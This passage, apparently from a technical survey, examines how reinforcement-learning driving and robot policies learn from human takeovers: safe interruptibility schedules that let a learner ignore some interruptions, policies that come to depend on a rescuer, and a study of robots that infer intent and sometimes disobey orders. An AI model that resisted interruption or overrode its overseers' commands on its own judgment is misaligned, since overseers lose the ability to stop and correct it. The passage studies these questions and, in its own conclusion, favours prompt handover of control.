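Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to let the learner ignore some interruptions. In one of their schedules, it obeys with probability 1 − c / log t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a car that had driven for a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps per second, would still ignore 7% of takeovers. A smaller c reduces this share but also gives the car less of the experience that takeovers cut short. No developer could use this schedule on a public road, although it works in a proof.

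### How much policies come to depend on a rescuer

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured this dependence outside driving. They trained 880 policies in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In most of the setups, an automatic system overrode unsafe actions during training. They then tested the policies with the override switched on and off. These are the success rates for the on-policy algorithm PPO with one type of override:

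| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Override on | Override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, most of the success disappeared when the override was removed. The spacecraft had to arrive within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the override enforced a speed limit that fell to about 0.24 metres per second at 20 metres. A policy could therefore leave most of the braking to the override.

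A small penalty for each overridden step narrowed the gap from 58 to 27 percentage points. Dependence also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, so a developer can't rule it out by testing a single policy.

The way Hamilton and colleagues stored the data may have contributed. In the setups shown in the table, the learner recorded the policy's chosen action with the result of the override. In the edge-lane example, holding course would then get a value of −1, as if it were no worse than steering back. Recording the executed action instead avoids this false entry but leaves the value of holding course at 0. Hamilton and colleagues tried this too, and those policies also did worse in two-dimensional docking without the override.

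Dependence was more common with PPO than with the off-policy algorithm SAC. This fits Langlois and Everitt's analysis, since PPO learns from the rewards that follow executed actions, while SAC uses the policy's own next action in its target. But SAC had trouble learning to dock at all, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Policies trained without overrides, but with a penalty for breaking the safety limits, were consistently among the best when tested alone. Their training included their own failures, which a supervising driver is meant to prevent.

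The clearest case in driving of a policy depending on its human overseer is the version of HACO without a takeover cost, which never reached a destination by itself. Li and colleagues explain that without this cost, the Q-values reflect the combined behavior of the human and the policy, not the policy alone. Yet HACO's target uses the policy's own next action, as Virtual Sarsa does, which in theory should keep the human's influence out of the Q-values. That theory applies to learners that have a reward function and store a separate value for every state and action, whereas HACO has no reward and estimates its values with a neural network. Using the policy's own next action in the target is therefore not enough to prevent dependence on the human in practice.

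#### Credit for mistakes that a human repaired

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on Q-values directly in experiments with a robot arm, which earned a reward only for completing its task, with a discount factor of 0.98. If the arm makes a mistake and a human rescues the attempt, which succeeds 50 steps later, the success can give the mistake a Q-value of up to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, even though the attempt might have earned nothing without the human.

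HIL-SERL, a standard method, overestimated the value of mistakes that a human then corrected. In all five tasks, the learned values exceeded the discounted rewards that actually followed, by 0.019 to 0.114. Those rewards already reflected the human's rescue, so the values were too high even for a robot arm with a human helping it.

Their own method, PACT, corrects the values as follows:

1. A neural network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1.
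2. If the estimate drops before a takeover, the program marks the stretch from the drop until progress resumes, or until the takeover, as faulty.
3. At the takeover, the program compares the Q-values of the policy's action and the human's. If the policy's action has the higher value, it subtracts the difference from the targets for the faulty stretch, with more weight on later steps.
4. The policy also learns directly to move towards the human's action and away from its own.

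The average success rate rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On one task, the success rate after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the fourth step and 60% without correcting the Q-values. Much of the gain on that task therefore came from the Q-value correction, which removes undeserved credit.

PACT's values were 0.042 to 0.152 lower than the rewards that followed. The arm would have earned less without the rescue, so this gap isn't necessarily an error. The method can fail on tasks with repeated or backward movements, which may look like lost progress. The same problem could arise when a car reverses out of a blocked street.

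*ReF-HIL* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that learn from recorded total rewards. Bonuses can spread backwards too, as PVP's +1 labels do. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives the learner a bonus at states where a human intervened. In a simple navigation task, a single set of Q-values spread this bonus to all the states the learner had visited. *Q-OIL* fixed this by adding a second set of Q-values, based only on the task reward, and using it to calculate the future part of the learner's targets.

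### Lowering the value of untried actions

One response to the edge-lane problem is to assign pessimistic values to actions the car has never carried out. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this in the MetaDrive simulator, with a trained driving program as the supervisor. In states where the supervisor took over, the paper's method, EGPO, lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions and raises those of the supervisor's actions. In the edge-lane example, lowering the value of holding course from 0 to −2 would be enough to make the car steer back.

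Assigning low values to overridden actions, as HACO and PVP do, has a similar effect. Both approaches avoid the crash in the example without the crash having to happen. But how much they lower an action's value doesn't depend on how dangerous the action was, so if the driver takes over to stop at a bakery, driving past the bakery also gets a lower value.

The size also matters when the car has to decide whether to enter the lane at all. Suppose the car alone steers back after only 95% of drifts. The lane is then worth

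10 − 0.1 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000) ≈ 4.9

so the car should choose the middle lane, which pays 8. With a value of −2 for holding course, the same calculation gives 9.9, and the car still chooses the edge lane.

EGPO also requires the policy to keep the expected discounted number of overridden steps below a limit C while maximizing reward. In effect, each overridden step carries a penalty that, unlike a fixed takeover penalty, rises when there are too many overrides and falls when there are few. However, the limit still allows some dependence on the supervisor, and EGPO's safety proof covers only the car with its supervisor, not the policy driving alone.

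When the driver overrides an action, a program could simulate what the action would have led to and store that result beside the real one. In the example, the learner would record −1,000 for holding course, without an actual crash. Hamilton and colleagues describe such a method but leave testing it to future work. Leike and colleagues mention a related proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation.

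This is the only one of these replies that can get both the order and the size of the values right, but it needs an accurate simulator. It is easy to predict that a drifting car will hit a barrier. But when the driver brakes because another car is merging, the outcome without the braking depends on what the other driver would have done, which the log doesn't contain.

### If the rescuer stays

Depending on a rescuer is harmless if the rescuer is always there and never fails. Some robots have a safety filter, a program that checks each action and replaces dangerous ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter that guarantees safety can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation, so that the policy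 learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. With such a filter, 9.9 would be the correct value for the edge lane.

A supervising driver in a production car also stays, but doesn't catch everything. If the driver catches a share p of the drifts and the car holds its course in the rest, the lane is worth

10 − 0.1 × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1,000)

The lane's expected score is 8.9 points if the driver catches 99% of drifts, 7.9 at 98% and slightly below 0 at 90%. An attentive safety driver during training can make the lane look better than the middle one, even though it is worse for an ordinary owner who misses one drift in fifty.

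### When a takeover in one car misleads another

A takeover can distort learning even in a car whose own driver never intervenes. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which Adam's car drives ahead of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars learn from a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for following too closely. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. But when Bob's car is close behind, Adam fears a collision and doesn't brake. Bob's car therefore makes faster progress by following too closely, and it learns to do so.

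Suppose Bob's car earns 10 points a minute for undisturbed driving, loses 1 for following too closely, and loses 3 if Adam takes over to brake. If Adam brakes only when the car keeps a safe distance, it earns 7 points at that distance and 9 by following closely. Without takeovers, the safe distance would earn 10. The car therefore learns to follow closely, and if Adam later needs to brake because of snow, it is too close for him to do so safely.

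Running Q-learning separately in each car doesn't solve this. With Q-learning, overrides of a car's own actions need not affect what it learns, but Adam's takeovers are part of the traffic that Bob's car learns from.

El Mhamdi and colleagues define "dynamic safe interruptibility" for such cases. Under this definition, learners must keep trying every action, and for a given state, action and set of Q-values, the next update must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Learners that can observe every car's actions meet both conditions if they use Q-learning and explore enough, but learners that know only their own actions do not.

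In these cases, the remedy is to leave the interrupted steps out of training. Whenever someone takes over in any of the cars, every car receives a signal and its learner discards that step. Bob's car would then learn only from the times when Adam's car was driving itself.

The proof requires that, once the state and actions are known, an interruption gives no further information about what happens next. Real takeovers often violate this. If drivers take over whenever a pedestrian steps into the road, discarding those steps removes every such case from the log. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that discards every step leading to a certain state will treat that state as unreachable. In the edge-lane example, removing the driver's corrections would leave both responses to a drift at 0, with no evidence for steering back. The remedy also requires cars to signal takeovers to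 each other, which is easier within one manufacturer's fleet than in mixed traffic.

### Drone policies with memory

The policies discussed so far choose each action from the current state alone. Some policies also keep a memory of recent observations, which helps when the sensors show only part of the scene. An override can disturb this memory, because the memory keeps updating while a human is steering.

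In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied temporary overrides in simulated drone navigation. A drone had to cross a 20-by-20-metre area among ten other aircraft, with information about at most three of them at a time. Each test flight with an override had a matching flight without one, so the difference between them showed the override's effect.

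In about 48% of the pairs, the uninterrupted flight succeeded and the flight with one two-second override failed. The figure was about 30% when the two seconds were split into four half-second overrides, so one long override was more harmful than several short ones of the same total length.

Part of the harm occurs because the drone is in a different place when it regains control. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one and left the drone's position unchanged. This raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Clearing the memory after the override increased collisions, presumably because it also erased useful information.

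A better solution was to give the policy its last proposed action and a signal showing whether someone had overridden it as additional inputs. Conrad and colleagues tested three network designs with these inputs. Collisions after the drone regained control fell from 15% of pairs to between 4% and 6%, and failures caused by the override fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%. The ordinary policy had trained with the same kinds of override, so exposure to them alone had not solved the problem. Flights without overrides were about as successful as before, or more so.

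In a smaller test, one human operator intervened in 40 flights per design. The share of failures caused by the override fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. When overrides began automatically as another aircraft came close, the results were less consistent, and one design brought almost no improvement.

The drones flew in two dimensions under simplified physics, so the figures don't apply to cars. But a driving policy with memory could have the same weakness, and drivers often keep control for longer than two seconds. A developer would have to test how such a policy drives after the driver hands back control, as well as when nobody intervenes.

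## Deciding how far to trust a correction

A takeover is evidence, but not proof, that the driving policy made an error. The evidence is weaker if the same driver often takes over when nothing is wrong.

Suppose that 5% of the policy's plans are unsafe, and that the supervising driver takes over in 90% of the unsafe cases and 2% of the safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a plan was unsafe if the driver took over:

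P(unsafe | takeover) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

A nervous driver might catch just as many unsafe plans but also take over in 10% of the safe cases. The probability that one of this driver's takeovers was needed would then be only 0.32.

The same rule applies when the driver does nothing. With the first driver, the risk that the plan is unsafe falls from 5% to 0.5%. With a driver who notices only 40% of unsafe plans, it falls only to about 3%.

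| Driver | Takes over if unsafe | Takes over if safe | Risk after a takeover | Risk after no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 2% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Nervous | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Inattentive | 40% | 2% | 51% | 3.1% |

These figures change as the policy improves. If only 0.5% of its plans are unsafe, the probability that a plan was unsafe when the attentive driver took over is only 18%. The driver still raises false alarms at the same rate, but most of the policy's errors are gone. Equal sampling therefore gives each correction more weight as takeovers become rarer, even though each takeover is then weaker evidence of an unsafe plan.

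The calculation also covers only the policy's plan, not the driver's response. If the driver responds well in 80% of necessary takeovers, the probability that a takeover was necessary and the driver's action was good is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. RLIF relies only on the takeover being necessary, while a policy that copies the correction also relies on the action being good.

Developers rarely know these rates for ordinary roads, so practical methods have to estimate reliability in some other way.

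### When inferring works better than obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the question in theory. At each step, a human gives a robot an order, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or distance to other cars, and only the human knows the weights. The human usually orders good actions, but not always. The paper models human choice as in the puddle example, but divides the value by β instead of multiplying by it, so a large β here means nearly random orders.

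An obedient robot carries out every order, while an inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the weights and then takes the action with the highest expected value. If a driver has slowed down behind cyclists 19 times and then presses the accelerator by mistake, the obedient robot accelerates and the inferring robot slows down.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers what the human wants gets at least as much reward on average at every step as one that simply obeys, if its model of the human is right. The inferring robot can always choose the ordered action, so it departs from the order only when the evidence favors something else. When the human's orders are worse, the robot eventually gains more by inferring, but it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

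A robot with a wrong model can do worse than an obedient one. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, this could happen when the robot's model lacked some of the features, which led it to disobey too often. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient robot.

An extreme case shows why missing features matter. If speed is the only feature on a car's list, the car always values either its top speed or its lowest speed most. No weight makes 30 km/h better than both 50 km/h and standing still, so the car would never follow an order to slow from 50 to 30, however often the driver repeated it.

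Misjudging how error-prone the human is does less harm if the robot picks the weights that make the past orders most probable. Doubling the assumed β doubles the estimated weights without changing how the robot ranks actions. A robot that also relies on prior beliefs about the weights lacks this protection. The result assumes a single β for all orders, so it doesn't cover a driver who is careful in town and distracted on the motorway.

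Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the weights estimated from each order alone would lead to the action ordered. If too many orders fail this check, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one using plain inference when features were missing and equally well when none were.

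The proofs assume that one decision doesn't affect the next situation, which is untrue of driving. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now.

### Giving up the wheel and believing the correction

In that model, obeying an order means carrying it out. A supervised car has to decide separately whether to give the driver control and whether to learn from what the driver then does.

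When a driver tries to take over, the car should give up control at once. Even with the nervous driver, refusing would be wrong in about a third of cases, and the car has no time to find out which. The driver may also have seen something that the sensors missed. An unneeded takeover usually wastes a few seconds, whereas refusing a necessary one can kill someone. Milli and colleagues mention a child who accidentally switches a car to manual driving as a case where the car should disobey, but it can guard against this by checking who is in the driver's seat, without judging the driver's reasons.

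Training on a correction can wait until the developer knows what happened after the takeover and can compare it with others at the same place. A mistake accepted during training can also affect every car that receives the update. The argument for interpreting a correction therefore applies to training, while the argument for obeying it applies to control of the car.

### Letting a program decide when the human drives

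Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, assume that people judge driving better afterwards than in the moment. Their method, AGSA, works as follows:

1. A gating program decides at each step whether to call the human. It compares the estimated long-term value of calling with that of leaving the policy in control.
2. The human drives for a few steps, then judges whether the call was justified and whether their own driving was better than at the previous call.
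3. The gating program learns from these judgments.
4. The driving policy gets the same rewards as in RLIF, except that the program's calls take the place of the driver's takeovers. It doesn't train on the human's actions.

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in the MetaDrive simulator with students who had little or no experience of it. They also added random delays and speed changes to make the human driving worse. These are the results after 20,000 training steps:

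| Method | Steps requiring human attention | Test success | Safety cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 7,900 | 40% | 5.8 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 19% | 3.9 |
| PVP | 20,000 | 17% | 6.1 |

The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road. AGSA's car had more of these per episode than RLIF's, but it also earned about 55% more reward. The safety cost per unit of reward was nearly the same for both, so AGSA made the policy more capable but not clearly safer.

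A bad gating program can ruin the policy. When Xue and colleagues replaced their gating program with one that imitated human decisions to take over, a simulated walking robot's average score fell from 118 to 6. A simulated hopping robot's average score fell only from 94 to 90.

They also derive a guarantee that the human and the policy driving together earn at least as much reward as the better of the two would alone, minus 2ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error in the reward that the program learns from the human's comparisons. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no driver can earn more than 100. The subtracted term reaches 100 at ε = 0.005, so an error that small in one situation can make the guarantee worthless.

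AGSA's treatment of missed hazards is more worrying. The human judges only the calls that the program makes and can't step in without being called, so if the program overlooks a danger, the human never gets to give a warning. On a road, the driver would still need to be able to take over at any time, and the learner would need a way to use those takeovers.

### Switching between a human-trained policy and a self-trained one

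In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Tianjin University (2025) first train a policy to learn from a human, using their version of PVP. They then train a copy of it on a hand-written reward to improve on what it learned, while keeping the original available.

A network estimates the future reward of each policy's next action as a bell curve with mean Q and standard deviation σ. The probability that the self-trained policy's action is better is

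P = Φ((Q_self − Q_human) / √(σ_self² + σ_human²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The car uses the self-trained policy only if P is above 85%. If the means are 12 and 10 and both standard deviations are 1, P is 92% and the self-trained policy drives. If both standard deviations are 2, P is 76% and the human-trained policy drives.

In MetaDrive, success rose from 83% after the first stage to 91% after the second, and crashes per test episode fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The second stage took 950,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the first, so some of the gain comes from longer training. A similar algorithm without human help reached 77% after a million steps.

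The switching rule made the transition to the second stage smoother. Performance temporarily fell by about 20%, compared with 50% when the car chose the action with the higher mean and 70% when it always used the self-trained policy. The car still crashed about 140 times during the second stage, when no human was supervising. A separate test on campus roads did not compare the car with and without the switching rule.

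The probability P helps the car move away from bad habits it picked up from the human, but only where the reward shows that they are bad. It doesn't estimate whether any particular correction was right.

If the estimates are wrong, the rule can fail systematically. The self-trained policy learns to choose actions that the network rates highly, so it tends to find those that the network overrates. The standard deviation doesn't reliably prevent this, because it describes how much rewards vary, and the network can output a small value for a situation that the car has hardly ever met. In the edge-lane example, the car would stop following the cautious human-trained policy because it had never experienced a crash.

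The theorem that Li and colleagues offer as a safety guarantee doesn't solve this. At their chosen threshold, the term meant to limit the loss changes sign, so the guaranteed improvement wrongly grows as the estimates become more uncertain. The rule supports the weaker conclusion that switching should help on average if the network's estimates are accurate.

### Predicting what would have happened

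Another way to judge a correction is to estimate what the policy would have achieved without it. Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues did this in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), using the driving simulator AirSim and a policy that controlled only the steering. They used one neural network to predict the next camera image and reward, and another to predict whether the car would crash. With both networks, they simulated four steps of the policy's driving from the moment of the intervention and compared the total reward with what the human earned.

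The human did better than the policy was predicted to do in 94.2% of the interventions. Nobody let the policy continue to see what would have happened, so this figure doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are. In the example Sygkounas and colleagues illustrate, the human earned 2.22 points and the policy's predicted total was 2.04. The reward predictions were off by 0.06 on average, so over four steps the errors could add up to 0.24, more than the 0.18 difference between the two totals.

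The crash predictions were right 93% of the time in the environment used for training and 83% in a new one. A filter built on them would be least reliable in unfamiliar places, where corrections matter most. Four steps are also too few to judge a correction to a slow drift, because a timely correction would earn little extra reward before the simulation ended. Sygkounas and colleagues used the comparison only for analysis, so it didn't remove any corrections from training.

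During training, one study gave human actions a weight between 0 and 1 in the Q-value update, regardless of how good each action was. Lowering the weight gradually from 1 to 0 worked best, with an average reward of 235 in a new environment, compared with 157 when the weight stayed at 1, 82 at 0.5 and 78 at 0. However, the experiments with human input had only two runs per setting.

The poor result at 0.5 may arise because the update splits credit for the outcome between the human's action and the policy's, although the car carried out only the human's. Sygkounas and colleagues attribute the poor result to conflicts between human and policy inputs. The human stepped in at fixed intervals, so the study doesn't test how to interpret a driver's decision to take over.

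### Correcting with an imperfect reward

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, assume that the human and the reward function are both unreliable, but usually in different situations. In their method, ICoPro, a person reviews short recordings of the policy's driving and can replace an action with a better one. The learner uses these corrections in the following loss:

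loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_h)

Here m(a) is 0 for the human's action a_h and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose the margin is 1, braking has a Q-value of 3 and driving on has 5. If the human chose braking, the loss is (5 + 1) − 3 = 3. It falls to 0 once the Q-value of braking is at least 1 higher than that of driving on. The learner also makes ordinary temporal-difference updates with the imperfect reward, which can move the Q-values back if the correction was bad.

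In a simple highway simulator, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of a simulated supervisor's corrections with random actions. Their method worked well as long as fewer than 25% of the corrections were random. At 50%, the policy still did much better than the supervisor.

They also tested it with fewer than 500 human corrections and a reward that penalized only crashes. The car crashed in 22% of episodes. A policy cloned from the same corrections crashed in 41%, at a slightly lower average speed.

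Random errors are an easy test because they tend to cancel out. But a real driver's errors can be biased in the same direction as the reward's. If the reward favors speed and drivers often take over to exceed the limit, as in Porsche's study, the takeovers and the reward make each other look correct. Jiang and colleagues leave the question of when driver errors and reward errors offset each other to future work.

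A rare warning keeps its effect here if later rewards are consistent with it. But if the reward has no term for splashing pedestrians, thousands of ordinary updates will favor driving fast through puddles, and only the margin loss will favor slowing down. The outcome depends on the weight of each loss, which the developer chooses without knowing whether the reward or the correction is right.

### Keeping only corrections that succeed

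In parking, a correction can be judged by its result. In *ParkingWorld*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a parking policy in a simulator built from scans of real car parks. When the policy fails, the simulator goes back to a saved moment and a human shows how to recover. The program keeps the correction only if the car ends up parked, and stores it with the failed attempt.

In simulation, the policy parked successfully in 88% of 200 trials, compared with 72% for a policy trained with a standard method of storing human corrections. On a real Changan car, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials (80%), compared with 13 of 20 (65%) for the other policy. The real-car difference could easily be due to chance.

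A correction can succeed without being skillful, so clumsy maneuvers that end in the parking space stay in the data. Yu and colleagues found that performance could peak and then fall, though it stayed above the original policy's. They suspect that the policy overfitted to the abrupt corrections people made with a mouse and keyboard.

The filter can also discard difficult cases. The published algorithm adds a failed attempt to the training data only together with a successful correction. If the operator can't repair the failure and gives up, the algorithm discards both the failed attempt and the unsuccessful correction, including the evidence that the policy needed help.

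Yu and colleagues also describe SafeHIL-RL, a 2024 method that guards against unreliable human guidance by sharing control according to a "potential field", a map of how dangerous each position around the car is. The map can include only hazards the car has detected, so if the driver swerves around rubbish that the sensors missed, the swerve would look unnecessary.

### Reliability by situation and by type of movement

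Other methods measure how much human corrections vary. None of those below has been tested on driving, but the idea is easy to apply to cars. If drivers brake in much the same way at a red light but steer around a parked van in many different ways, the policy could stay close to the human's actions at the light and rely more on its own reward near the van.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) presents SiLRI, a method that estimates how much human actions vary in each state and adjusts how strongly the policy has to imitate them accordingly. On real robot tasks, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed.

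Corrections can also be consistent in one respect and variable in another. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that the spread of human corrections to a robot arm differed about threefold between joints. Their method therefore predicts a mean correction and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the action. It limits the average of

((policy's action − predicted human action) / σ)²

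over all dimensions. In a car, the two dimensions could be steering and braking. If the policy differs from the human by 0.2 in both, and σ is 0.4 for steering and 0.1 for braking, the two terms are 0.25 and 4. The policy then has to stay close to the human's braking but has more freedom in steering.

BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% for a method that doesn't estimate reliability. When Zhao and colleagues used a single limit for all dimensions, the policy did just as well at plugging in a phone charger but much worse at hanging up a snack package. They warn that the reliability estimate is less trustworthy where there are few corrections.

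For driving, the more serious problem is that σ reflects how consistently people act rather than how well. If every driver brakes late for pedestrians, σ is small and the policy has to brake late too. If one driver in a hundred brakes at an empty-looking junction because a child is hidden behind a hedge, this unusual action may increase σ and give the policy more freedom to deviate from it.

Reliability can also change within a single correction. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, describes how operators of a humanoid robot often hesitate or pull back its hand when they take over. The method gives a large penalty at the end of this phase, so the learner treats the phase as undesirable and learns mostly from the recovery that follows. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. Policies trained with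 HG-DAgger, which copies the whole correction, did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

The same rule could be dangerous in a car. The robot pauses before the operator takes over, but a driver has to take over while the car is moving. The first second of a correction may be clumsy, but it may also include the emergency braking that prevented a crash.

### Keeping rare warnings

A filter based only on probabilities can discard the most valuable data. Out of 1,000 plans, the nervous driver takes over from 45 unsafe ones and 95 safe ones. Each of these 140 takeovers has a 32% chance of being necessary, so a filter that keeps only takeovers with a chance above 50% discards them all, including the 45 that were necessary.

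The cost of each kind of mistake should matter too. If p is the probability that the takeover was necessary, making the policy more careful in that situation is worthwhile when

p × cost of leaving the error > (1 − p) × cost of needless caution

At p = 0.32, this holds if leaving the error is more than about twice as bad as needless caution, which seems likely if the error could injure someone. But if the developer sets the ratio too high, the car would be cautious almost everywhere. At 100 to 1, the threshold is about 1%, so even the 3% risk after the inattentive driver does nothing would be a reason to slow down.

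More evidence can help separate real warnings from false ones. If a second nervous driver independently takes over from the same plan, the probability that the plan was unsafe rises from 32% to 81%. Fleets can collect such evidence at a badly marked junction, but not when a child runs into the road once. Two drivers may also react to the same harmless thing, such as steam from a manhole, and then the second takeover adds little evidence.

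For one-off events, someone can review the recording. Suppose a reviewer recognizes 80% of the necessary takeovers and 80% of the unneeded ones. Of the nervous driver's 140 takeovers, the reviewer would keep 36 necessary ones and 19 unneeded ones, so 65% of the kept takeovers would be necessary. The reviewer would also reject nine necessary takeovers, which is a good reason to store rejected takeovers instead of deleting them.
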